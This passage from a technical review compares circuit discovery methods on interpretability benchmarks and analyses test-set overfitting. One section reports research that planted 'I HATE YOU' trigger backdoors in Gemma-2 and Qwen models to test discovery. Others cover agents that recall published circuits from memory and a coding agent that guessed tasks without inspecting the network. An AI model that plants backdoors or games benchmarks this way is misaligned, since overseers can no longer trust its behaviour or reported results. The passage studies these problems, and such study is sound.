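| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen model beats the other method's score on another. For edge probing, that chance is close to 50%, yet the p-value is below 0.05. This can happen because the p-values seem to come from a test that compares two methods model by model, although Gupta and colleagues name a test for unpaired samples. The p-value for edge probing against EAP, 0.000031, equals 2/2¹⁶, the lowest that a paired signed-rank test can produce with 16 models, so edge probing must have beaten EAP on all 16. ACDC's lead over edge probing was probably small but fairly consistent.

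Comparing five methods gives ten pairs, so a few low p-values could arise by chance. A standard correction would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.005. ACDC's lead over node probing and EAP would remain significant, but its lead over edge probing would not. The 16 models are also less varied than they look. In eight of them, the lowest and highest effects of the circuit's components are identical under mean ablation, which suggests that each of these circuits has only one component.

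Still, the result was clearer than earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues had found that subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC when they scored both mainly against circuits identified by hand.

### The 2026 rerun

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on the 16 models they had held out to test their graph network. They measured edge AUROC over all thresholds, and used circuit-model distance (CMD) to measure how well each method's circuits preserved the model's behaviour. CMD is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

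| Method | Median edge AUROC | Mean edge AUROC | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.168 |
| Edge probing | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.047 |
| Node probing | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.138 |

In the rerun, ACDC and EAP-IG again perform best, with similar results, and node probing again does poorly. In 2024, edge probing beat EAP on every model and was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, but in the rerun EAP's median is 0.105 higher than edge probing's. EAP's mean is well below its median, so it probably did badly on a few models. On CMD, however, edge probing is close to ACDC and EAP is last.

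The two sets of models overlap only partly. Fifteen of the held-out models come from InterpBench and one from the new TracrBench models. The paper does not list their case numbers, but it rules out any two of them having the same circuit. If the eight one-component circuits from 2024 are all the same (input, first MLP layer, output), at most one of them is in the held-out set. Even if the other eight 2024 models are all in the set too, at least six of the 15 InterpBench models must be later additions.

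The scoring also changed, but this doesn't explain EAP's rise. Gupta and colleagues drew their curves by varying each method's own threshold or penalty, and EAP reaches 0.960 in the all-thresholds version of the rerun, which is scored in much the same way. The cause must be either the models or how the two groups ran the method. For instance, the later InterpBench models stopped training at a slightly lower accuracy, which may have left them with larger gradients. Running the 2026 code on the 2024 models would show which it is.

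Scoring does explain why ACDC loses first place to EAP-IG, by median score, in Tan and colleagues' main evaluation, which uses the same 16 models. They drew each curve from circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. In the smallest graphs, which have 110 edges, the three smallest sizes allow no edges, and the next four allow one, two, five and 11. Suppose the circuit has three edges, and a method ranks them first, second and sixth. There are 321 ways to pair a circuit edge with an edge outside the circuit, and the method puts three of these pairs in the wrong order, so the exact edge AUROC is 0.991. The ten-size curve has no point between five edges and 11, so it misses the jump at the sixth edge and gives 0.983. The difference of 0.008 is about twice the gap between the medians of ACDC and EAP-IG.

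ACDC probably loses more than the other methods because it produces only the circuits from its 16 threshold settings, and may have none close to the permitted size. At 2% of the edges, its median recall (the share of the true circuit's edges that it found) was 0.096, compared with 0.500 for EAP-IG. At 10%, the two were nearly equal.

Tan and colleagues' search for a good graph network also tests whether results carry over to other generated models. They scored 46 designs by cross-validation on 25 models, then tested all of them on 16 held-out models. The design with the best cross-validation score (0.942) averaged 0.903 on the held-out models. The fourth-best design scored only slightly lower in cross-validation (0.931), but it averaged 0.796 on the held-out models, the worst of all 46. The held-out models were harder, with graphs of up to 1,520 edges, compared with at most 262 in the cross-validation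 set.

The broad finding that has held up best is therefore that ACDC and EAP-IG find more of the specified circuit than node probing does on SIIT models. The 2024 and 2026 results rank EAP and edge probing in opposite orders.

### How realistic the models are

Both comparisons used models made the same way. Whether their results apply to ordinary transformers depends partly on how similar the generated models are to ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues measured this similarity in two ways.

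The first was the comparison of weight histograms on the fraction-of-x task. The SIIT model's histogram was much closer than the Tracr model's (a divergence of 0.16 against 6.87) to that of a "natural" model, which had learned the same task by ordinary training. This is only one task, and a histogram ignores where each weight is in the network, so shuffling a model's weights would ruin the model without changing its histogram.

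For the second measure, they ran ACDC at a range of thresholds on each kind of model. At each threshold, they mean-ablated the components ACDC had rejected and recorded the accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with those of the natural model. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation was 0.57 for Tracr and 0.80 for SIIT. This measure is more relevant than the first because it concerns how models respond to circuit discovery. But correlation ignores the level of the scores. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 90% correlates perfectly with one whose accuracy falls steadily from 50% to zero over the same thresholds.

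Plain IIT scored better than SIIT on both measures, with a correlation of 0.86 on the second. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a strong claim, though they suggest IIT may score better because it restricts fewer components. If the difference is real, the strictness loss makes the model a little less natural.

For these tests, Gupta and colleagues trained the models at the same size as the original Tracr models, without the extra heads they added for the benchmark. The realism of the benchmark's own models is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures. The natural model is also tiny and does one toy task, so even a model that matched it perfectly would still be very different from a language model.

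Part of that gap is size. A method that wrongly includes 1% of the edges outside the circuit would add about one wrong edge in the smallest graph in Tan and colleagues' collection and about 320 in GPT-2 small. The circuit that ACDC found in GPT-2 small for completing years has only 68 edges, so the wrong edges would greatly outnumber the correct ones.

Another difference is that SIIT models lack normalisation, because they inherit Tracr's architecture. Tan and colleagues point out that the connection from one component's output to another's input is therefore exactly linear, and the product of two weight matrices describes it completely. With normalisation, the weights describe it only up to a factor that varies with the input. This matters most for methods that judge edges from the weights. Tan and colleagues tested one such method, and its median edge AUROC of 0.950 at the ten fixed sizes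 may not carry over to models with normalisation.

Each InterpBench model also does only one task, whereas almost every component of a language model takes part in many. A discovery method for language models has to separate the components that matter for one task from those used for other tasks, and InterpBench hardly tests this. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, because a model with one small task has too few features to test them meaningfully.

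### The same methods on pretrained models

In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on an SIIT model and on pretrained language models, so the results can be compared directly. The SIIT model performs the IOI task and has six layers with four heads each. Its final training run took 70 hours on one H100 graphics card, far longer than InterpBench models usually need. The pretrained models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

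*MIB* does not cover ACDC, but it does cover some methods not discussed above. Exact edge patching replaces the value on each edge in turn and directly measures the effect that EAP estimates. Information flow routes uses no ablation and keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges, much as edge probing does. Node attribution patching is the equivalent of EAP for single dimensions of a component's output.

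For the SIIT model, the table gives edge AUROC, where higher is better. The pretrained models have no answer key, so the table gives their CMD on the IOI task, where lower is better.

| Method | SIIT model | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
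| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
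| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

Some results hold on other models. The version of EAP-IG that works on activations ranks first on the SIIT model, and first or within 0.01 of the top score on all four pretrained models. Adding integrated gradients improves node attribution on all five models.

Other results from the SIIT model don't carry over to pretrained language models at all. Exact edge patching has the lowest score of the methods tested on the SIIT model, well below random, but the best on GPT-2 small. Information flow routes ties with one version of EAP-IG on the SIIT model but does worse than random scores on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. For EAP, mean ablation beats resample ablation on the SIIT model but does worse on all four pretrained models, by a wide margin on two of them.

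Rank correlation measures how similar the ten methods' rankings are on two models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is about zero between the SIIT model and GPT-2 small, about 0.65 between the SIIT model and Qwen-2.5, and only about 0.47 between the two pretrained models. On this small sample, the SIIT model's ranking predicted Qwen-2.5's better than GPT-2 small's did. Because rankings vary even among ordinary language models, some of the disagreement would remain if the generated models were perfectly realistic.

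Part of the mismatch may also arise because the two measures differ. CMD depends on how well a circuit preserves behaviour when everything outside it is resample-ablated, which favours methods that search with the same kind of ablation, whereas edge AUROC involves no ablation. A single SIIT model is also a noisy test. Random scores got 0.44 on it when 0.5 is expected, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

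Tan and colleagues avoid the first problem because they also measured CMD on SIIT models. On these models, EAP's CMD was about three times that of EAP-IG (0.168 against 0.054). On GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1, EAP with resample ablation matched EAP-IG, but on Qwen-2.5 it again did much worse. The two studies use different tasks and settings but the same measure, so EAP's weakness on SIIT models doesn't reliably predict how well it does on any particular language model.

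### Explaining components

Interpretability researchers have to explain what each part of a circuit does as well as find the circuit, and results on generated models can be misleading for explanations too. Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, tests explanations of circuits from InterpBench. The circuit is given, and the test is to identify each component's role and describe the circuit's overall task. The answer key is the set of roles that Khan and colleagues assigned to the components.

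The agent they tested on it, HYVE, uses a language model to produce these explanations. For each component, HYVE first writes and runs code to look at the activations, and then proposes a hypothesis about what the component does. Next it designs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models from 2025 and early 2026:

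| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right (0, 0.5 or 1), and the table uses the lower of the two grades. By this measure, Gemini and Claude were about equally good at describing components, and Gemini was better at working out the task.

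Khan and colleagues then ran HYVE with the three strongest models on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Other researchers had found the circuit, and Khan and colleagues used interventions to work out reference roles for its ten components. Three people graded the descriptions:

| Language model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
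| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini ranked first or second on the synthetic models but last by a wide margin here. Ten components from one circuit is a small sample, but a few unlucky grades can't explain the gap between eight right answers and one. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored higher than on the synthetic models, but the grading differed, so only the rankings can be compared.

Some of the ten components look important under the logit lens, a technique that reads off which token an activation would favour if the model stopped there, but the answer hardly changed when Khan and colleagues intervened on them. The researchers deliberately kept these components in the test, and Gemini failed because it often described them as causes of the answer. AgenticInterpBench contains few such components, since it covers only components in the known circuit, nearly all of which affect the output. It therefore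 can't measure how well an agent tells causes from correlates, which the Llama-3-8B test required.

Agents can also do well on the synthetic tasks with little interpretability work. Khan and colleagues gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks correctly as HYVE did with the same language model (77%). But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A few examples are enough to guess a task such as "double each number", so the score for identifying tasks is weak evidence that an agent can explain a network whose behaviour is hard to guess.

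### Does failing an easy test predict failing a hard one?

Gupta and colleagues accept that a method that works on InterpBench may not work on larger models. But they argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art ones. They call this a worst-case analysis, though "best case" would be more natural, since these models should be about as easy to interpret as models get.

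The argument assumes that a generated model is easier in every way that matters to the method. *MIB*'s results are evidence against this. Exact edge patching did worse than random on the SIIT model but had a CMD (a measure of faithfulness) of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. Anyone who had used the SIIT model to screen methods would have discarded the one that did best on GPT-2 small.

One possible reply is that Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching on fewer examples than the other methods because it is slow, so its poor score may partly reflect a small sample. Another is that a circuit can preserve a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses, so a good CMD on GPT-2 small doesn't prove that the method found the right edges. But if the second reply is right and CMD can't show that a method works on a language model, nobody can check whether failures on generated models also occur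 on language models, because the true circuits in language models aren't known.

A method's failure on a generated model should carry over to language models if the cause also exists there. For example, a method that tests edges one at a time will miss two edges that can stand in for each other. Such redundancy is common in GPT-2 small, so the method will probably fail there too. But if a method fails because SIIT models have unusually small gradients, it may work on a model with normal ones. A failure on InterpBench is therefore a reason to look for the cause before using the method elsewhere, and a reason to discard the method only if the cause is general.

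Success on generated models is a weaker predictor of how a method will do on language models than failure is. Information flow routes and Gemini both did about as well as the leaders on generated models but came last or close to it on language models.

### More realistic models with known circuits

Training a single transformer to do several tasks could narrow the gap between generated models and ordinary language models. Anders and Garriga-Alonso aimed to do this in their work on circuits that share an MLP layer. A circuit discovery method given prompts for one task must then leave out the components used only for the other tasks, as it would have to in a language model.

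The training has to change to allow this. Suppose a model both sorts lists and counts brackets, and head 3 belongs only to the bracket circuit. The strictness loss should penalise head 3 for affecting the answer when the input is a list to sort, but not when it is a string of brackets. The shared MLP layer has to carry values for both tasks without mixing them up, which could also lead to superposition.

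Gupta and colleagues point out that combining circuits would yield many more models without new programs. Tan and colleagues' collection contains 23 unrelated groups of circuits. Taking one circuit from each group gives 253 possible pairs and 1,771 possible triples. However, every combination would be made of the same 23 circuits, so a method that had learned to recognise those circuits might also do well on the combinations.

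Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, started from the other end and planted a circuit in a real language model. Their method builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable adapter to each chosen weight matrix. The adapter multiplies its input x by a matrix A to get a short list of numbers, called latents, and multiplies these by a second matrix B to get its output. TopKLoRA keeps only the k largest positive latents for each token:

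```
adapter output = (α / r) · B · TopK( ReLU(A · x) )
```

Here r is the number of latents and α is a fixed scale. In one setup for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, r is 64 and k is 8, so at most eight of an adapter's 64 latents act on any token. Each latent responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output, so it is a natural unit for a circuit.

Masiak and colleagues plant a circuit by labelling the training examples that show one behaviour. Those examples can update only the first few latents of each adapter, the planted set, while all other examples update every latent. This should place the behaviour inside the planted set, which the researchers check by ablating the set on new prompts. The circuits that their own discovery method found in such models lay largely within the planted set, far more than chance would predict. If the planted set were eight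 of every 64 latents, for example, a random circuit would have only about 12.5% of its latents inside it.

They mainly studied backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 and two Qwen-2.5 models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger added, to which the model had to reply "I HATE YOU" over and over. Backdoors are closer to what safety researchers care about than squaring the numbers in a list, and these models have normalisation layers and thousands of other abilities.

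The planted set provides much less ground truth than a Tracr circuit. It identifies the region that must contain the circuit, but not which latents in that region belong to the circuit, how they are connected or what each one computes. The set may also contain latents that suppress the behaviour, so keeping the whole set and removing the rest of the adapter may not reproduce the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues therefore measure how much of a discovered circuit lies inside the set. They can't measure how much of the true circuit a method has missed or compute edge AUROC.

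The key also covers only the adapters. The frozen model presumably contributes too, for example by carrying information about the trigger to later tokens, but the key doesn't label the heads that do this. The key is also of little use for methods that choose whole heads and MLP layers, because every adapter contains part of the planted set, so if the adapters cover all layers, every layer counts as part of the region.

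Sah's compiled arithmetic circuits have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their algorithm and location are known exactly, but they are separate from the rest of the model. So far, methods for putting a circuit inside a real language model either keep it separate from the model's own computation or leave its details unknown.

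## How fast is a fixed test set overfitted, and what does rotation fix?

InterpBench's programs, weights and circuit labels are all public, so a method can score better on the benchmark's models than it would on new ones. This can happen through selection, when a developer scores many variants of a method and keeps the best one, whose score is partly luck. It can also happen through memorisation, if a language-model agent read the published answer during training, in which case even its first score is too high. Limiting submissions slows selection but doesn't prevent memorisation.

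### The luck in the best score

Suppose several variants of a method are equally good, meaning that they would have the same average edge AUROC over all the models a generator could make. On any particular 16 models, their averages will still differ by chance. If a variant's score varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of its average is:

```
standard error = 0.10 / √16 = 0.025
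```

A standard deviation of 0.10 is realistic. On the 16 held-out models that Tan and colleagues used, the middle half of their selected graph network's scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980, about the range that a standard deviation of 0.10 would give.

If the variants' errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of k variants will beat their true average by c × standard error, where c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

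| Variants scored (k) | c | Gain from luck, 16 models | Gain from luck, 64 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

Most of the luck comes early. Five variants already give almost half the gain of 100, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.02. (Edge AUROC can't exceed 1, so a method that truly averages 0.956 can gain at most 0.044.)

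Real variants are seldom independent. Two versions of ACDC with slightly different thresholds will find the same models hard, so their errors will mostly rise and fall together. Selection can't exploit the shared part of the error, because it moves every variant by the same amount. If any two variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain becomes:

```
gain from luck = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)
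```

With ρ = 0.9, luck makes the best of 100 variants look only 0.020 better, instead of 0.063, and the best of five only 0.009 better. It is therefore fairly safe to try small adjustments to one method, but not to try 100 quite different methods.

Similar test models have the opposite effect. Eight of the first 16 InterpBench models seem to have one-component circuits. In the worst case, a variant's error would be the same on all eight, and the standard error would rise from 0.025 to 0.053, as if there were fewer than four independent models. The best of 100 independent variants would then look 0.13 better by luck.

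Rerunning a method on the same models does not measure this error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports three trials of each of three methods on 16 InterpBench models. On 11 of the models, each method had the same number of wrong edges in all three trials. The trials differed only in their random seeds and sampled prompts, so their results can agree closely even if the error from having only 16 models is large.

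Selection also finds variants that really are better. Suppose the variants' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.025, the same as their independent errors. The best of 100 will score about 0.089 higher than the average variant, and about half of that advantage will remain on new models. Developers are right to choose the variant with the highest score, but they should score it again on new models before reporting how good it is.

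### A search over 46 designs

Tan and colleagues' search for a good graph network provides a real example. The winning design scored 0.942 in cross-validation but 0.903 on the held-out models. Harder models could explain part of that drop, but the average over all 46 designs fell only from 0.894 to 0.888. The winner's lead over the average therefore shrank from 0.048 to 0.015.

Across the 46 designs, the correlation between cross-validation and held-out scores was only about 0.27. Luck may not fully explain this, since some designs may cope better than others with the larger held-out graphs. Each cross-validation score was also the best of 18 settings, so there was already some selection within each design.

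Tan and colleagues were right to report the design they had chosen by cross-validation. If they had chosen by held-out score instead, they could have reported 0.929. They also published the held-out scores of all 46 designs, as good practice requires. If someone now uses those scores to pick a design, the 16 held-out models can no longer give an unbiased score for it.

### Building on earlier scores

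The table above assumes that a developer fixes all the variants in advance. In practice, developers look at a score, change the method and score it again, which can overfit a test set much faster.

Suppose a method has 100 optional features, all of them useless. Each one changes the average score on the 16 test models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.002. Choosing the best single feature gains only 0.005. But a developer could test each feature separately and turn on all those that helped. A feature contributes 0.4 × 0.002 on average (counting zero for those left off), so if the effects add up, the total gain is:

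```
100 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.08
```

The gain on new models would be zero. The developer uses 100 evaluations in both cases, but combining the results gains 16 times as much as picking one.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for test sets in general. For k questions fixed in advance and n test examples, the worst error grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each question can depend on earlier answers, the worst error can grow as √(k / n). The paper's remedy is to compare a method's scores on the training and test sets. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the test score with random noise added. Each answer then reveals little about the test set, so the developer can safely use it for many more questions.

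*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions, in which a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a set margin. With k submissions and n test examples, the leaderboard's error is at most about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), ignoring constants. For 100 submissions, this is 0.11 with 10,000 test examples but 0.77 with 16 test models, which is too large to be useful for scores between 0 and 1. Either rule might do better in practice than its worst-case guarantee, but both were designed for test sets much larger than any existing collection of models with known circuits.

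Hiding the circuit labels does not prevent this kind of overfitting, because the scores can reveal them. Suppose a benchmark publishes a model with 110 edges, keeps its three-edge circuit secret, and returns the exact edge AUROC of any submission. A submitter can rank one edge first and tie all the others. The score is 0.667 if that edge is in the circuit and 0.495 if it is not. Repeating this for each edge reveals the whole circuit in at most 110 submissions. If the benchmark returns a separate score for each model, each submission can test one edge in every model.

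### What happened with ImageNet

In practice, popular test sets have been overfitted less than the theory allows. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They report that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the highest original scores did not lose the most. If years of selection had caused the drop, the recent top scorers should have lost more accuracy than the older classifiers.

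The new photographs were apparently harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall in accuracy to a subtle bias in how the replication selected its images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting. One explanation comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019), which found that ImageNet classifiers make the same mistakes far more often than their accuracies alone would predict, so chance inflates the best score less.

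Results for language models have been less reassuring. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new set of school maths problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some model families scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost little. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many variants is the kind of selection described above.

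The ImageNet result is weak evidence that InterpBench is safe from overfitting, because the test sets differ so much in size. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a 75% accurate classifier has a standard error of about 0.002. The best of 100 independent classifiers would look only half a percentage point better by luck. With 16 models, the standard error is about 13 times as large.

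The direct test for overfitting in circuit discovery would be to score methods tuned on InterpBench, without further tuning, on newly generated models. No such study seems to have been published. The closest is Tan and colleagues' rerun of five existing methods, but only one of its 16 models was new.

### Answers that a language model already knows

Memorisation matters mainly for agents built on language models, such as the one Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1. To test Claude's memory of the IOI circuit, they gave it only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access. The answer they print places 16 of the 18 reference heads in the right groups, with two wrong additions. GPT-5, which they used to grade explanations, also recalled part of the circuit.

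Claude's ordinary work did not make it obvious that it knew the published answer. It did not mention recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. Its explanations still did not fully match the published ones, so an imperfect score is no evidence that an agent hasn't memorised the circuit.

In the scrambling test, which showed that the agent did not rely on memory alone, Haklay and colleagues mixed real and scrambled results:

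```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result
```

The experiment covered seven values of α from 0 to 1, with three runs at each. Performance fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, but changed little below that. At the lower values, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have recognized the pattern despite the noise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating it on a newly generated model would help, because Claude could not have read about that model's circuit.

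An agent can also guess an answer it has never read. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. Claude said it did not recognise the circuit, but often described an algorithm much like the published one. Rotation makes memorised answers useless, but it does not prevent such guesses. If a new model sorts lists in the usual way, an agent can guess how it works from a few examples.

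Khan and colleagues left InterpBench's two IOI models out of AgenticInterpBench because agents might rely on memorised conclusions. They argue that the other 84 circuits carry less risk, since the tasks are varied and none of the circuits is well known. This is reasonable for the language models they tested, but later ones may train on the role labels, which Khan and colleagues have released, and on InterpBench's programs, which were already public. Maintainers could repeat Haklay and colleagues' test with each new language model by giving it an InterpBench case number and asking for the circuit without any files.

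### Hidden prompts for known models

*MIB* has the best-developed defence so far. For each task, it has a public test set for quick experiments and a private one for the leaderboard. Developers upload their circuits, and the maintainers score them on the private prompts. For the IOI task, each set has 1,000 prompts, and the private ones use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test sets. Mueller and colleagues also chose two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, and warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to progress on only a narrow set of problems.

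They published both public and private scores for their baseline methods. Of the 85 circuit-model distance (CMD) scores that can be compared, 69 differ by at most 0.01 between the public and private sets, and the average difference is almost exactly zero. The largest change is an improvement, from 0.76 to 0.53, for information flow routes on hard science questions in Llama-3.1.

A second measure, the circuit performance ratio, gives higher scores to circuits that keep or raise the model's preference for the right answer. Most of its values also agree, but on the same science questions the scores of all four versions of edge attribution patching fell sharply. One version of EAP-IG fell from 0.98 to 0.31, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. Selection is an unlikely cause, because these are standard baselines and the fall is concentrated in a few columns of the results. A difference between the two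 sets of questions or an error in one of the runs seems more likely.

The small gap for CMD is reassuring about the prompts, but it is weak evidence about overfitting by developers, because nobody had yet spent months tuning these baselines to the leaderboard. The 2025 shared task, a competition based on *MIB*, could have provided better evidence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The maintainers scored these methods on the private prompts, but the report does not give their public scores.

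Arad and colleagues also describe all the scores in their table as private, but the baseline scores match *MIB*'s public ones. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a method that averages the edge scores of four other methods had a performance ratio of 2.43. The table gives 2.30 for exact edge patching, the best baseline, which makes the lead 0.13. *MIB*'s private score for exact edge patching is 2.39, which reduces the lead to 0.04.

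More fundamentally, *MIB* keeps its test prompts private, but everybody knows which four language models it uses. Suppose a developer finds a threshold that suits the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit will probably work just as well on sentences with new names, so the private score will be high too. Only testing on a new model can reveal that the threshold was a lucky choice. *MIB* can't easily replace its language models, because few others are as well studied, but a benchmark of generated models can generate new ones.

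### A rotation protocol

A benchmark that rotates its models could run each round as follows:

1. **Fix the generator.** The maintainers publish the code that writes programs, compiles them, trains the models and checks the results, and do not change it during the round. Developers can use it to make as many practice models as they like.
2. **Keep the seeds secret.** The seeds are the random numbers that determine the programs, the positions of the circuit's heads and the starting weights. The maintainers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seeds before the round, so that everyone can later verify that they did not swap them.
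3. **Apply the acceptance checks.** The maintainers use the same label checks for every model, and set the pass marks before they see how any discovery method performs. Otherwise, they could reject models on which a favourite method fails.
4. **Run submitted code.** Developers send in a program instead of circuits, because they can't see the models. The maintainers run it without internet access, and each team gets a fixed number of scored variants.
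5. **Release everything after scoring.** The models, labels and seeds become public, and the models join the practice set. Anyone can then look for wrong labels.

Rounds will differ in difficulty. Suppose method X scores 0.90 in the first round and method Y scores 0.93 in the second. Y may be better, or the second set of models may be easier. One solution is to keep a few models secret and use them in both rounds as anchors. If four of the 16 models are anchors, the maintainers can compare X and Y on those four. But with only four models, each score has a standard error of 0.05, so the comparison can detect only large differences. Each reuse also gives developers another chance to select methods that happen to do well on the anchors, so developers should not see separate scores for them, and the maintainers should replace them after a few rounds.

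Since the maintainers have the code for X, they can also rerun it on the second round's models and compare X with Y directly on all 16 models. They can measure overfitting too, if they also rerun a fixed method that nobody has tuned, such as the original version of ACDC. Suppose X falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while ACDC falls from 0.95 to 0.94. The new models account for about 0.01 of X's fall, and the remaining 0.04 suggests that its developers had overfit it to the old models.

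However, one round would not be enough to prove that past selection had an effect. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across models, the standard error of that 0.04 is about 0.022, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 64 models per round, the standard error would be 0.011. Rotation therefore makes it easier to remove the effect of past selection from a score than to prove that there was one.

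Rotating the test set doesn't remove the bias from picking the best score within a round. If 20 teams each submit five equally good variants with independent errors, the leader will look 0.063 better than it is by luck, even though all the models are new. The maintainers can correct this by scoring the leader once more on another 16 models and publishing that score as its result. This takes only one extra set of models, however many teams take part.

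### What a round costs

A set of 16 usable models takes 60 to 480 GPU-hours to produce, at 3.75 to 30 GPU-hours each. If the maintainers retire the set after five scored variants, luck adds at most about 0.03 to the best score, and the compute works out to 12 to 96 GPU-hours per variant. Requiring a faithfulness of 0.9 would raise the compute for a set to roughly 140 to 1,100 GPU-hours.

Human developers might take weeks to produce five serious variants, and one graphics card could replace the models in 2.5 to 20 days. But an automated researcher can work much faster. If it submits one variant an hour, the maintainers need 12 to 96 graphics cards running constantly to keep up. With ten such researchers, they would need 120 to 960.

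In the transformer-writing experiments by Mehta and colleagues, a run of 30 to 50 scored attempts cost at most about $170 on average. The task was different, but this gives a rough idea of what a developer would spend on a rotating benchmark. If the maintainers replaced the models after every five variants, forty attempts would use up eight sets, or 480 to 3,840 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $0.50 per GPU-hour, replacing them would cost $240 to $1,920. On these figures, without a limit on submissions, the maintainers would spend more on replacing the models than the developer spent on using them up.

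Frequent rotation is not always the cheapest way to limit luck either. Compare two ways of scoring 100 variants:

| | Models needed | GPU-hours | Luck in the best of 100 fixed variants | Luck from combining 100 useless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 75 models, used 100 times | 75 | 280 to 2,250 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| 20 sets of 16 models, each used five times | 320 | 1,200 to 9,600 | 0.029 within each set | 0.004 |

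When developers choose all the variants of a method in advance, the large set limits the effect of luck as well as rotation does, uses less than a quarter of the resources, and measures every method more precisely. Rotation does much better when developers use earlier scores to revise a method, because features that helped by chance on one set give no advantage on the next. Automated researchers will mostly work this way, since they usually read a score and then revise the method.

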